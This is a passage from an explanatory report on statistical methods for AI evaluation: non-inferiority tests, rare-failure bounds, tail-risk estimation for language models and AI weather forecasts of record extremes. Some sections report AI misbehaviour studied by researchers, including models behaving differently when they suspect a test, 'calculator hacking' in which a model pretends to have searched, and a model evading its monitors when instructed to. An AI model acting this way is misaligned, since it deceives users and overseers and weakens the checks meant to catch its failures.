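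The true loss was barely over the limit, so 512 cases were unlikely to reveal it, and releasing this model would have done little damage. But the rule also does badly with larger losses. In another example from Zhang and colleagues, the true loss is 0.20, four times the permitted 0.05. With a standard error of 0.10, the rule still releases the model 56% of the time.

### Detecting when a language model gets worse

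Better tests can find smaller losses. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, developed one for developers who compress a language model or change how it runs to make it cheaper. They give the original and the modified model the same questions and count only those on which one is right and the other wrong. If *b* is the number of questions that only the original gets right and *c* the number that only the modified model gets right, the test uses

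$$\hat q=\frac{b}{b+c}$$

If the two models are equally accurate, each of these questions is like a coin toss, and $\hat q$ should be close to one half. This is a one-sided version of a test that Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It is more sensitive than comparing the two accuracies as if they came from separate sets of questions, because that comparison can overstate the uncertainty by a factor of about two.

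In one experiment, a version of Llama-3.1 8B that stored some intermediate results less precisely scored 0.79 percentage points lower than the original on 25,282 questions. About 2,280 answers changed between right and wrong, roughly 1,240 for the worse and 1,040 for the better. A split at least that uneven would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries, so a statistical test flagged the drop. The test didn't flag four variants that should have been equivalent to the original, such as a second run of the same model, although 1.3% to 2.8% of their answers also changed between right and wrong.

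Kübler and colleagues combine several benchmarks in three ways. The first pools all the questions, which works best if the loss is spread widely. The second compares the largest standardised drop on any benchmark with the largest drop that chance would produce across all of them, which corrects for multiple testing. The third, *Fisher's method*, combines the p-values of the separate benchmarks. They flag a model if any of the three p-values is below 5%, so the false alarm rate could in theory reach 15%.

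The second method, the largest-drop test, is the most useful for finding a loss in a single area. One compressed model lost only 0.11 points overall and passed the pooled test (p = 0.21), but the largest-drop test flagged it (p = 0.014). This might be a real loss on one benchmark that the average hides, or a false alarm, since the study tested 17 variants. The smallest loss that Kübler and colleagues report detecting, 0.3 points on a larger model (pooled p = 0.025), could also be a false alarm for the same reason.

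They also suggest saving time by removing questions whose result never changes when the original model answers them ten times with some randomness. This risks missing rare failures. For one compressed model, the reduced set left out 356 of the 2,472 questions whose result changed after compression. Some of those may be new failures, which the original model always answered correctly and the compressed one got wrong.

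### Non-inferiority tests

However sensitive a test for harm is, passing it doesn't prove that there is no harm. A *non-inferiority test* reverses the burden of proof. The evaluator first sets a margin *δ*, the largest loss that would be acceptable, and then assumes that the new system is worse by at least that much unless the data show otherwise. If $\hat D$ is the new system's score minus the baseline's, with higher scores being better, and *σ* is its standard error, the new system passes at the 5% level when

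$$\hat D-1.645\,\sigma>-\delta$$

Suppose the margin is two points and the new system scores half a point lower. With a standard error of 0.4, the lower limit is −1.2 and the system passes. With a standard error of 1.5, the limit is −3.0 and it fails, because the data can't rule out a loss of more than two points. Weak data now count against release. In Zhang and colleagues' example with a true loss of 0.20, a non-inferiority test lowers the chance of release from 56% to less than 0.1%.

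A system can also be significantly worse and still pass. If the margin is two points, a loss of one point with a standard error of 0.3 passes because it is clearly smaller than the margin, even though the loss is clearly real. The choice of margin therefore matters more than any other part of the test. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) fixes the margin before anyone sees the data, which prevents a developer from measuring a loss of three points and then deciding that four would have been acceptable. It uses two points for accuracy but recommends a smaller margin where a wrong action has very serious consequences.

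Failing the test doesn't show that a system is worse. *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task* (2026) tested compressed code-writing models with a margin of three points, or about 16 of 542 tasks. After correction with Holm's method, the three-billion-parameter model passed easily (p < 0.001), while the 1.5-billion and seven-billion models narrowly failed (p = 0.051 for both). The correction was appropriate because the study made a separate claim for each size.

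### When every test has to pass

To show that a new system has no unacceptable loss on any critical target, the evaluator runs a non-inferiority test on each target at the ordinary level *α* and accepts the system only if it passes all of them. This procedure, called the *intersection–union rule*, doesn't need a correction for multiple testing.

Suppose a system is accepted only if it passes a test on every target. If it has an unacceptable loss on one target, accepting it requires a false pass on that target, which has a probability of at most *α*. Further tests can only make acceptance less likely, and this limit holds whether or not the targets are correlated. But if the claim is that the system is better on at least one target, each extra target adds another chance of a lucky result.

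*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026) applies the rule to two benchmarks for image generators and accepts a new method only if it is non-inferior on both. In the 32-group simulation by Zhang and colleagues, the harmful model was released 2.6% of the time under this rule, compared with 99.7% under the rule based only on tests for significant harm.

A correction is still necessary if a developer tries many candidate models on the same test data and releases any that pass. Zhang and colleagues simulated 100 candidates, all slightly harmful. At least one passed in 97.5% of the simulations without a correction for the number of candidates, and in 3.0% with the correction.

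The rule's main drawback is that it also rejects good systems. If a good system has a 90% chance of passing each of 20 independent tests, it has only a 12% chance of passing them all. *The Price of Correlated Tests* (2026) points out that requiring every test to pass does not protect against this error. When Zhang and colleagues tried the rule on small networks that recognise handwritten digits, it rejected every new version, including some from a series that was more accurate on average. They had only 35 to 37 test images per digit and a margin of three percentage points. With so few images, their cautious method put the lower limit about 41 points below the measured difference. Even a version with no measured loss would have needed about 6,700 images per digit to pass.

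Small permitted losses can also add up. If a test allows a loss of up to two points and each of ten successive versions scores one point below its predecessor, every version may pass, but the tenth is ten points worse than the original. Comparing each new version with a fixed older version, as well as with its predecessor, prevents this.

A non-inferiority test on an average can still miss a rare, severe failure. In the earlier example with 1,000 cases, the new system made one very large error but had the lower mean error, and it would pass a non-inferiority test on the mean error with a margin of 0.1. To catch such a failure, the evaluator has to set a margin for the rate of severe failures or for a tail measure.

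## Why a test with no failures says little about rare ones

A margin for the rate of severe failures helps only if the test is large enough to show whether a system stays within it. Suppose a new system completes 1,000 tests without a severe failure. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

### The rule of three

If a system fails each test with probability *p* and the tests are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean run, set this probability to 5% and solve for *p*:

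$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad n\ln(1-p)=\ln 0.05\approx-3$$

For small *p*, $\ln(1-p)$ is almost exactly $-p$, so

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The *rule of three* says that if *n* tests produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. The 99% limit is about 4.6/*n*.

The rule is familiar in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, when some were reporting series of operations without any deaths or complications. The limit shows how high the failure rate could plausibly be after a test with no failures. It is not an estimate of the rate, which may be zero.

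OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report, describes a simulation in which GPT-6 Astra and an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, each worked on 54,218 coding tasks taken from employees' past use. A monitor graded any misbehaviour by severity, and neither model received a flag at level 4, the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. By the rule of three, the true rate for either model could still be as high as 1 in 18,000 tasks, even if the monitor missed nothing.

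### The arithmetic of scale

A limit of 1 in 18,000 sounds low, but whether it is low enough depends on how often people use the system:

| Failure rate | Chance of no failure in 1,000 tests | Tests needed for a 95% chance of seeing one | Expected failures in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 90% | 30,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99% | 300,000 | 100 |
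| 1 in 1 million | 99.9% | 3 million | 10 |

A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 will almost certainly not appear in 1,000 tests, but will occur about 100 times in 10 million uses. Some services reach 10 million uses within minutes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that rate, a one-in-a-million failure would occur 2,500 times a day.

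*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) also multiplies the failure rate by the number of uses, but calls the result a first-order approximation because it assumes independent uses under fixed conditions. If the uses were dependent, failures would cluster, but their expected number would stay the same. A change in conditions is more serious because it can alter the failure rate.

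### Comparing two low failure rates

A scorecard has to show which of two systems fails less often, so a limit on one system's failure rate is not enough. Suppose the new system fails once in 10,000 uses on average and the baseline three times. If an evaluator tests each system 1,000 times, the systems tie 69% of the time, usually because neither fails. The new system has fewer failures 24% of the time, and the baseline has fewer 7% of the time. When there is a winner, it is therefore the wrong system almost one time in four.

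To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two failure rates $p_1$ and $p_2$ at the usual 5% level, the evaluator needs about this many tests of each system:

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

For failure rates of 1 and 3 in 10,000, the formula gives about 78,000 tests per system. In that many tests, the evaluator should expect about 8 failures from one system and 24 from the other. If both rates were ten times lower, the number of tests would be ten times higher.

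Comparisons work once there are enough failures to count. In OpenAI's simulation, Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. If the two models were equally likely to receive each flag, a split at least that uneven would occur less than once in 1,000 tries. This is good evidence that the monitor flags Astra less often for that kind of misbehaviour. Neither model received a flag at severity 4, so the simulation can't show which is safer at that level.

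In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) further trained a small language model, Qwen3-8B, to write code that compares passwords and similar secrets without leaking information through timing. Both the original model and the retrained one typically showed no failures in 2,000 attempts, so a test of that size couldn't show whether the training had helped. Confirming the improvement took a few hundred thousand attempts in total.

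The upper limits from the rule of three are a poor substitute for a direct comparison. Suppose the baseline failed once in 1,000 tests and the new system didn't fail in 1,000. Someone who compared the baseline's observed rate of 0.1% with the new system's upper limit of 0.3% would conclude that the new system is three times as bad. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that decision makers who use the rule to compare treatments may mix methods in this way and reach incoherent conclusions.

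### Tests that overlap or don't resemble real use

The rule of three assumes independent tests, but evaluators often write a few scenarios and vary the wording. If 1,000 tests consist of 50 scenarios in 20 versions each, and a system passes or fails all versions of a scenario together, there are only 50 independent tests. With no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is then about 6% instead of 0.3%.

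Repeating the same prompts has a similar weakness. Suppose 1% of the requests that people send always cause a failure. A random sample of 100 requests would miss all of them 37% of the time, and running each sampled request 100 times wouldn't change that.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real use. Suppose a system fails in 1 in 100 long conversations and never in short ones, and long conversations make up 2% of use. The overall failure rate is 1 in 5,000, but a million short tests would show no failures. A test made up of unusually difficult cases may have a far higher failure rate than ordinary use. Use also changes over time. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that such shifts, including deliberate attacks, can make catastrophic failures much more common.

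Language models can also often tell when they are being tested, so a model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass any number of them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) asked GPT-5.2 to classify records of its own behaviour as tests or real use. It classified 99% to 100% of the records from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5% of real conversations.

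Williams and colleagues at OpenAI take real conversations with an earlier model, remove identifying details and have the new model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 classified only 5% of these simulated conversations as tests, about the same share as for real conversations. For most kinds of misbehaviour, the failure rates in the simulation were within a factor of two to five of the rates after release.

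The largest prediction error for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the rate after release was 35.2, 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this gap to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, so a test that uses real conversations can still be unrealistic.

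### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

An evaluator can learn more from each test by measuring how close the system came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) does this with the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that a model's answer shows a certain behaviour. A query with a probability of 1 in 1,000 will usually get a harmless answer, but it is a clearer warning than one at 1 in a billion.

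Most of the risk usually comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities, and a larger deployment will include more extreme ones. Jones and colleagues estimate how quickly the maximum grows with *extreme value theory*, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. They first convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score:

$$\psi=-\log(-\log p)$$

Let *S(ψ)* be the share of queries that score higher than *ψ*. For many distributions, the logarithm of this share falls along an approximately straight line at the highest scores:

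$$\log S(\psi)=a\psi+b$$

Jones and colleagues fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the evaluation. The score that only one query in *n* exceeds, *Q(n)*, is the point where *S* equals 1/*n*, which gives

$$Q(n)=-\frac{\log n+b}{a}$$

Since *a* is negative, *Q(n)* rises with *n*. Converting it back into a probability gives the forecast for the riskiest of *n* queries:

$$p_{\max}(n)\approx e^{-e^{-Q(n)}}$$

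In practice, each tenfold increase in the number of queries shrinks the exponent of the riskiest query's failure probability by the same proportion. Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a failure probability of $10^{-6}$ and the riskiest in 1,000 has $10^{-5}$. The exponent has shrunk by a sixth, from 6 to 5. It should shrink by another sixth to about 4.2 for 10,000 queries, and then to about 3.5 for 100,000, which is a probability of roughly 1 in 3,000.

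Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. For each of 19 substances, another model wrote 100,000 queries. They used samples of 100, 500 or 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries, with four Anthropic models. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful answer, which they could calculate without generating answers.

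The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum 72% of the time, but the misses could be large, and the average error on a logarithmic scale corresponded to a factor of about 50. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time. An unbiased method would be too low half the time, so they err on the side of caution. A simpler method that fits a log-normal curve to all the queries was too low 72% of the time, probably because the many ordinary queries determine the shape of its curve.

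A deployment can also be risky when no single query is likely to cause a failure. If a model answers 100,000 queries that each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a failure, the chance of at least one failure is 63%. The extreme-value method also forecast this aggregate risk better than the log-normal curve did. With forecasts made from 1,000 queries, its average error was a factor of about 20, compared with about 300 for the log-normal curve.

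In a smaller but more realistic experiment, Jones and colleagues generated many answers to each query and checked them for a keyword that indicated useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the highest probability would exceed one half. The forecasts were closer to the true values in other experiments, which used multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. However, a model's choice on such a question may differ from what it would do in practice.

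### Importance sampling

The forecasts depend on good estimates of each query's failure probability, which take many samples when the probability is low. If it is 1 in 10,000, 500 answers would include no failure 95% of the time. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) apply *importance sampling*, an old statistical method for this problem, to language models.

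They generate answers with a modified version of the model that fails more often, then correct for the difference. Let *p(x)* be the original model's probability of giving answer *x*, *q(x)* the modified model's probability of giving it, and *h(x)* 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. With *k* answers from the modified model, the estimated failure rate of the original is

$$\hat r=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

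Suppose the modified model fails in 250 of 500 answers, and the original is 1/5,000 as likely to give each of those failed answers. Then each failure counts as 1/5,000, and the original's estimated failure rate is 250/5,000 divided by 500, or 1 in 10,000. In real data, the ratio between the two models' probabilities differs from answer to answer.

Angell and colleagues found that this method could estimate rates around 1 in 10,000 from just 500 answers. Its results generally agreed with those of ordinary sampling, which needed 10 to 20 times as many answers. They could not reliably check its estimates for the rarest failures, because their ordinary samples of 10,000 answers per query were too small to measure those rates well.

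Their ordinary samples also show why testing a single answer per query can be misleading. Two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, tied when they gave only their most likely answer to each of 313 harmful requests, with both answering 1.6% of them harmfully. After 10,000 answers per request, Llama had given at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%.

Small changes in wording also often shifted the estimated probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Another model rewrote each query in 25 ways, without trying to get around the safety training, and in one case the estimate rose from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000. So a low estimate for one query is weak evidence that a similar one is low-risk. Estimates for many queries are more useful, and Angell and colleagues could use 30% of the rewritten queries to predict the worst-case risk among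 the other 70%.

Importance sampling can go wrong if the modified model fails in different ways from the original. If the original sometimes makes an error that the modified model almost never makes, the sample may not contain that error, and the estimate will usually be too low. Reichherzer and colleagues saw large underestimates like this on programming tasks where the code could fail in several ways. Their own method measures the failure rate where failures are common and extrapolates back to the original model. With about 1,000 labelled answers, it estimated rates as low as about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of its 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

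Liu and colleagues use the original model instead of a modified one. Their method pauses the model partway through writing a batch of answers and groups the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It makes extra copies of answers in the rare, risky groups and drops some answers from the common, harmless groups. It then adjusts the weight of each answer so that every group keeps its share of the total probability, which makes the final estimate correct on average even if the grouping is poor.

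### What the estimates depend on

All of these methods estimate the rate of a failure that someone has already defined. An evaluator who measures the risk of dangerous chemical advice will learn nothing about an agent that deletes files.

They also need a reliable way to detect the failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, advises readers of a study with no adverse events to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a detector catches a share *s* of failures, the upper limit after *n* clean tests rises from 3/*n* to about 3/(*sn*), so missing half of all failures doubles the limit. False alarms matter just as much when failures are rare. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000 and the detector wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless answers, about 10 of every 11 flags will be false and the estimated rate will be about 11 times too high.

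Finally, the test queries have to resemble real ones. Jones and colleagues drew their small and large sets from the same source, so they tested the effect of more queries but not of different kinds of queries. Attackers are a particular problem because they adapt their queries to whatever works. The forecasts covered at most 1,000 times as many queries as the evaluation, whereas a popular service may need a forecast for millions of times as many. The methods that estimate a query's failure rate from few samples also need access to a model's weights or internal calculations, so outsiders can't use them on most commercial models.

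### Monitoring after release

Monitoring after release avoids unrealistic queries, because every case is a real one. It also provides far larger samples. A failure with a probability of 1 in 100,000 would occur about 100 times in 10 million monitored uses, which is enough to estimate its rate well if the monitor detects it. People may also notice kinds of failure nobody had thought to test for.

A developer who checks only a sample of replies can still miss rare failures, even when the sample is large. Williams and colleagues searched about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4 for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They assumed that they would notice any kind that appeared at least ten times, so the search could rule out only kinds that occur in more than about 0.003% of replies. At 2.5 billion messages a day, a rate just below that would mean about 70,000 cases a day. They also note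 that a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million.

OpenAI goes further with Astra by monitoring all external use in which the model operates tools, which it says takes significant computing power. But the monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade them when instructed to. A lack of alerts, like a test with no failures, is therefore weak evidence that rare failures don't occur.

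Reports from users are even harder to turn into a failure rate, because nobody knows how many failures go unreported. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug safety, regulators advise against calculating how often a side effect occurs from voluntary reports. For side effects that first appear after a drug is on the market, they recommend applying the rule of three to the earlier trials, although this can overestimate how common the side effect is.

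Monitoring usually finds a failure only after it has happened, which may be too late if a single one is catastrophic. Jones and colleagues suggest that a developer could get earlier warning by tracking the highest elicitation probability among the queries a deployed model receives and using its growth to forecast how much longer the deployment can continue at low risk.

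## Weather forecasting: do AI models that win most targets fail on record extremes?

Weather centres keep their old forecasts, so researchers can check how a model that wins on most targets did in rare, dangerous weather. In 2026 two groups did this for record-breaking extremes and reached opposite conclusions. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (April), Zhang, Fischer and colleagues found that AI models did worse than the physics-based HRES forecast on record heat, cold and wind. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (October), Wessel, Spuler and colleagues found that newer AI models did better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on record heat. The studies used different models, years and scores, and the choice of score affects the result a great deal.

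### Records in 2020

Zhang and colleagues compared HRES with GraphCast and two other single-prediction AI models, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. To define records, the researchers used ERA5, the reconstruction of past weather from which the AI models learned. For each land grid point *s* outside Antarctica and each calendar month *m*, the heat record is the highest temperature *x* in the data for 1979 to 2017:

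$$r_{s,m}=\max_{t\,\in\,m,\ 1979\text{–}2017} x_{s,t}$$

A later temperature above this value counts as a heat record, so an unusually mild January day can set one. Cold records use the minimum, and wind records use the highest wind speed ten metres above the ground.

In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Across 244,450 grid points and two times of day, about one case in 1,100 was a heat record, one in 3,400 was a wind record and one in 5,400 was a cold record. Events this rare hardly affect an average. Suppose a model has an RMSE of 2 degrees over all cases. If its RMSE on heat records rose from 3 degrees to 4, its overall RMSE would rise by less than 0.1%.

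Over all cases, the results broadly matched the AI models' scorecards, with GraphCast and Fuxi having lower temperature errors than HRES at most lead times and all three AI models having lower wind errors at nearly all of them. For record heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had lower errors than every AI model at almost all lead times, with the widest gap in the first few days. Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in data from 2018.

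The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which an event broke the record, mainly because their forecasts were too mild. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data. HRES slightly underestimated heat and wind records, and its error on cold records hardly changed with the margin. The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast roughly the right number. One plausible reason is that HRES relies on the laws of physics, which still hold in unprecedented weather, whereas a neural network has no examples of such weather to learn from.

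One heatwave can break records at many neighbouring grid points, so the 162,751 heat records represent fewer separate events. The agreement in results between 2018 and 2020, and between climate zones, is therefore better evidence than the sample size.

### The forecaster's dilemma

Evaluating forecasts only on cases chosen by their outcome can reward bad forecasts. Suppose a weather pattern leads to 33°C half the time and 37°C the other half, and the local record is 36°C. A forecaster who always predicts 35°C is off by 2 degrees every time, so the mean squared error is 4. A forecaster who always predicts 37°C is right half the time and off by 4 degrees the other half, so the mean squared error is 8. But if an evaluator looks only at the days that broke the record, the second forecaster has a perfect score.

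*Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015), by Sebastian Lerch and colleagues, named this problem. It warns that if people judge forecasts only after a catastrophe, "always predicting calamity becomes a worthwhile strategy". Conversely, *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) points out that even a well-calibrated forecast looks too mild if the evaluator picks out the extreme outcomes afterwards. In the example, the better forecaster is 2 degrees too low on every record day.

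Some of the AI models' underestimation is therefore unavoidable in this kind of test. But HRES showed much less bias on the same selected events, so either HRES predicts extremes too readily or the AI models have a weakness of their own.

Zhang and colleagues knew about the dilemma and ran two checks. The first used only cases in which HRES and the operational version of GraphCast both predicted a record, whether or not one occurred. A system that often predicts records that don't occur would do badly here, yet HRES still had lower errors. But this check covers far fewer cases and leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to predict.

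In the second check, Zhang and colleagues shifted all of a model's forecasts up or down by varying amounts. This trades *recall*, the share of actual records that the model predicts, against *precision*, the share of its predicted records that occur. HRES still had better precision than GraphCast at the same recall, which suggests that GraphCast's forecasts weren't merely too mild, since an upward shift should have fixed that.

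The choice of reference data leaves some doubt about both results. In the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues followed the usual practice of scoring the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own starting states. Those starting states were slightly less extreme than ERA5 for the heat and cold records found in ERA5, so HRES had a slightly easier target.

HRES also beat the operational AI models when Zhang and colleagues scored them all against the same starting states. But those states contain 338,235 wind records, more than six times as many as ERA5, possibly because their grid is finer. If a wind speed counts as a record only because a finer grid picks up stronger local winds, HRES has an advantage in predicting it.

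### Averages and single outcomes

Wessel and colleagues object to comparing these models with HRES. Squared-error training pushes the AI models towards the average of the possible outcomes, whereas HRES calculates one possible outcome. In the example with 33°C and 37°C, an ideal model trained on squared error would always predict the average, 35°C, and so never predict a record, although one occurs half the time. A system that picked one of the two outcomes at random would predict records about as often as they occur.

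*Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (Gneiting, Biegert and colleagues, 2025) includes a simulation in which the winning forecast depends on the score used. It compares several forecasts made from the same information. One gave the average outcome, and another gave a high value that the outcome would exceed only 10% of the time. The average had the lower RMSE, at 7.58 against 12.46. On a score designed for the high value, where lower is also better, the second forecast won with 1.43 against 2.58.

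This argument explains why the AI models predict too few records, but not why their errors on record days are larger than HRES's. In the example, the average forecast is off by 2 degrees on a record day, a squared error of 4. The system that picks an outcome at random is right half the time and off by 4 degrees the other half, so its mean squared error is 8. Picking at random is therefore worse than forecasting the average, even on record days. HRES must have some other advantage, such as its finer grid or a tendency to predict too much heat, or the AI forecasts must be milder than the average of the possible outcomes.

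In *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to settle the matter by comparing HRES with the operational versions of GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora, an AI model from Microsoft, on records in 2022. Zhang is also the lead author of the April study. The researchers started all four from the same data and scored them against the same data. In the table, "missed" is the share of records that a model didn't predict, and "false" is the share of its predicted records that didn't occur.

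| Model | Heat: missed | Heat: false | Cold: missed | Cold: false | Wind: missed | Wind: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 49% | 46% | 62% | 62% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 70% | 37% | 91% | 68% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 65% | 22% | 90% | 36% |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 94% | 43% | 96% | 76% |

HRES missed the fewest records of every type, but it also predicted 52% more heat records than occurred. The dilemma is therefore a concern for heat, but not for cold or wind, where HRES predicted about the right number of records.

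The ranking depended on the metric. HRES was generally best on squared error over the observed records, as in the April study. Biegert and colleagues then used a *threshold-weighted* squared error, which covers all cases but counts only errors that involve values beyond the record. For a record *t*, forecast *x* and outcome *y*, it is

$$s_t(x,y)=(y-t)_+^2-(x-t)_+^2-2(y-x)(x-t)_+$$

where $(z)_+$ is *z* if *z* is positive and 0 otherwise. On this metric, HRES did considerably worse than all the AI models at longer lead times. But the metric has a bias of its own. If the forecast is 1 degree below the record and the outcome 1 degree above it, the score is 1. If the forecast is 1 degree above and the outcome 1 degree below, the score is 3. A false alarm thus costs three times as much as an equally large miss, which is a strange choice for a service that warns people about deadly heat.

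The miss and false alarm rates are more useful because readers can decide for themselves how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For every 100 heat records, HRES correctly predicted 53 and gave 99 false alarms, while Aurora correctly predicted 27 and gave 11 false alarms. HRES therefore gave 26 more correct warnings and 88 more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a record is more than about 3.3 times as bad as a false alarm.

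Wind is a clearer case. HRES correctly predicted more than four times as many wind records as GraphCast, and its forecasts of records came true more often. The comparison slightly favours HRES because the reference data come from ECMWF's own forecasting system, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large gap.

Someone who knows that an AI model's forecasts are too mild can correct them. Biegert, Allen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events*, applied the same statistical correction to every model. The correction turns each single forecast into a range of probabilities, based on what happened when the model gave similar forecasts. After this correction, GraphCast beat HRES on monthly records of air pressure, heat, cold, wind and rain in 2020, at every lead time tested.

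GraphCast's forecasts therefore contain useful information about extremes, even when the predicted values are too mild. But the researchers fitted the correction to the same forecasts that they scored, so the result shows what GraphCast could achieve under ideal conditions. They also used a grid six times as coarse as GraphCast's own in each direction, which smooths out local extremes. A forecaster who used the operational GraphCast without the correction in 2022 would still have missed 70% of heat records and 91% of wind records.

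### Heat records in ensemble forecasts

An ensemble gives many possible outcomes, which avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single outcome. Wessel and colleagues compared ECMWF's 50-member ensemble with operational versions of the two Google DeepMind models, GenCast and FGN (whose operational version is called WeatherNext 2). They scored forecasts of temperature over land in 2022, up to five days ahead, against ECMWF's starting states.

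They also included a version of ECMWF's ensemble with a standard statistical correction, since weather services rarely publish raw model output. They fitted this correction at each grid point to forecasts from 2018 and 2019, so it used no weather data from 2022.

Depending on the lead time, 39% to 45% of heat records were hotter than every member of the physics ensemble, compared with 9% to 17% for WeatherNext 2. In London on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than in all 50 members of ECMWF's ensemble, even in the forecast made 12 hours earlier, while the AI ensembles gave a substantial probability to temperatures near the actual value.

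These miss rates also look only at records that occurred, so they have the same weakness as the April study's main test. An ensemble can reduce its misses by including wildly hot forecasts every day. To prevent this, Wessel and colleagues used *proper scores*, which on average are best when a forecaster gives the true probabilities. The simplest is the *Brier score*. If *p* is the forecast probability of a record, and *o* is 1 if one occurs and 0 otherwise, the score is $(p-o)^2$, and lower is better. If the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

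$$q(1-p)^2+(1-q)p^2=(p-q)^2+q(1-q)$$

The last term doesn't depend on the forecast, so the best choice is *p* = *q*. Exaggerating or understating the risk of a record makes the expected score worse.

The Brier score does not measure how far a temperature exceeds the record, so Wessel and colleagues also used the *threshold-weighted CRPS*, which applies the CRPS formula only to values above the threshold.

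The next table shows the main results for heat records. The Brier improvement is relative to ECMWF's raw ensemble for forecasts three days ahead. The last column divides the number of records that occurred by the number the ensemble's probabilities implied, so a value above 1 means the ensemble predicted too few.

| Ensemble | Records above every member | Brier improvement | Actual / predicted records |
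|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF, raw | 39–45% | – | 1.48 |
| ECMWF, corrected | 9–16% | 14% | 0.72 |
| GenCast | 11–21% | 21% | about 0.95 |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% | 24% | about 0.97 |

Statistically correcting the physics ensemble reduced misses as much as switching to AI did, but the corrected ensemble predicted far too many records, which hurt its proper scores. On the threshold-weighted CRPS, WeatherNext 2 improved on the raw ensemble by 22% to 24% across all thresholds from the hottest 10% of temperatures up to records, while the corrected ensemble improved on it by 11% to 12%.

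Wessel and colleagues compared the two AI ensembles and the corrected ensemble with the raw one in 420 tests, across both scores and all thresholds and lead times. All 420 (100%) showed a significant improvement after a correction for multiple testing. The AI ensembles also beat the corrected ensemble in 279 of 280 tests (99.6%). The targets were chosen for their extremes, but all the tests use weather from a single year.

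The 420-out-of-420 result is less secure than it looks, because which events count as records depends on the dataset. ECMWF's starting states contain 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contains 622,799, but only 317,268 appear in both. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 as the reference, ECMWF's raw ensemble had a better Brier score than the AI ensembles for records 72 hours ahead, but not 84 hours ahead.

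To resolve this, they used thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations. WeatherNext 2 had a better Brier score for station records than the raw physics ensemble, by 10% at 72 hours and 19% at 84 hours. But 50% to 52% of station records were hotter than every member of the AI ensembles, compared with 62% to 63% for the physics ensemble.

### How far the two studies conflict

The two studies mostly answer different questions. Zhang and colleagues show that someone who replaced HRES with GraphCast because of GraphCast's scorecard, and took its forecasts literally, would have got worse forecasts of record heat, cold and wind. Wessel and colleagues show that the best AI ensembles predicted record heat better than ECMWF's ensemble did in 2022. ECMWF has since made its ensemble's grid finer, so the gap may now be smaller.

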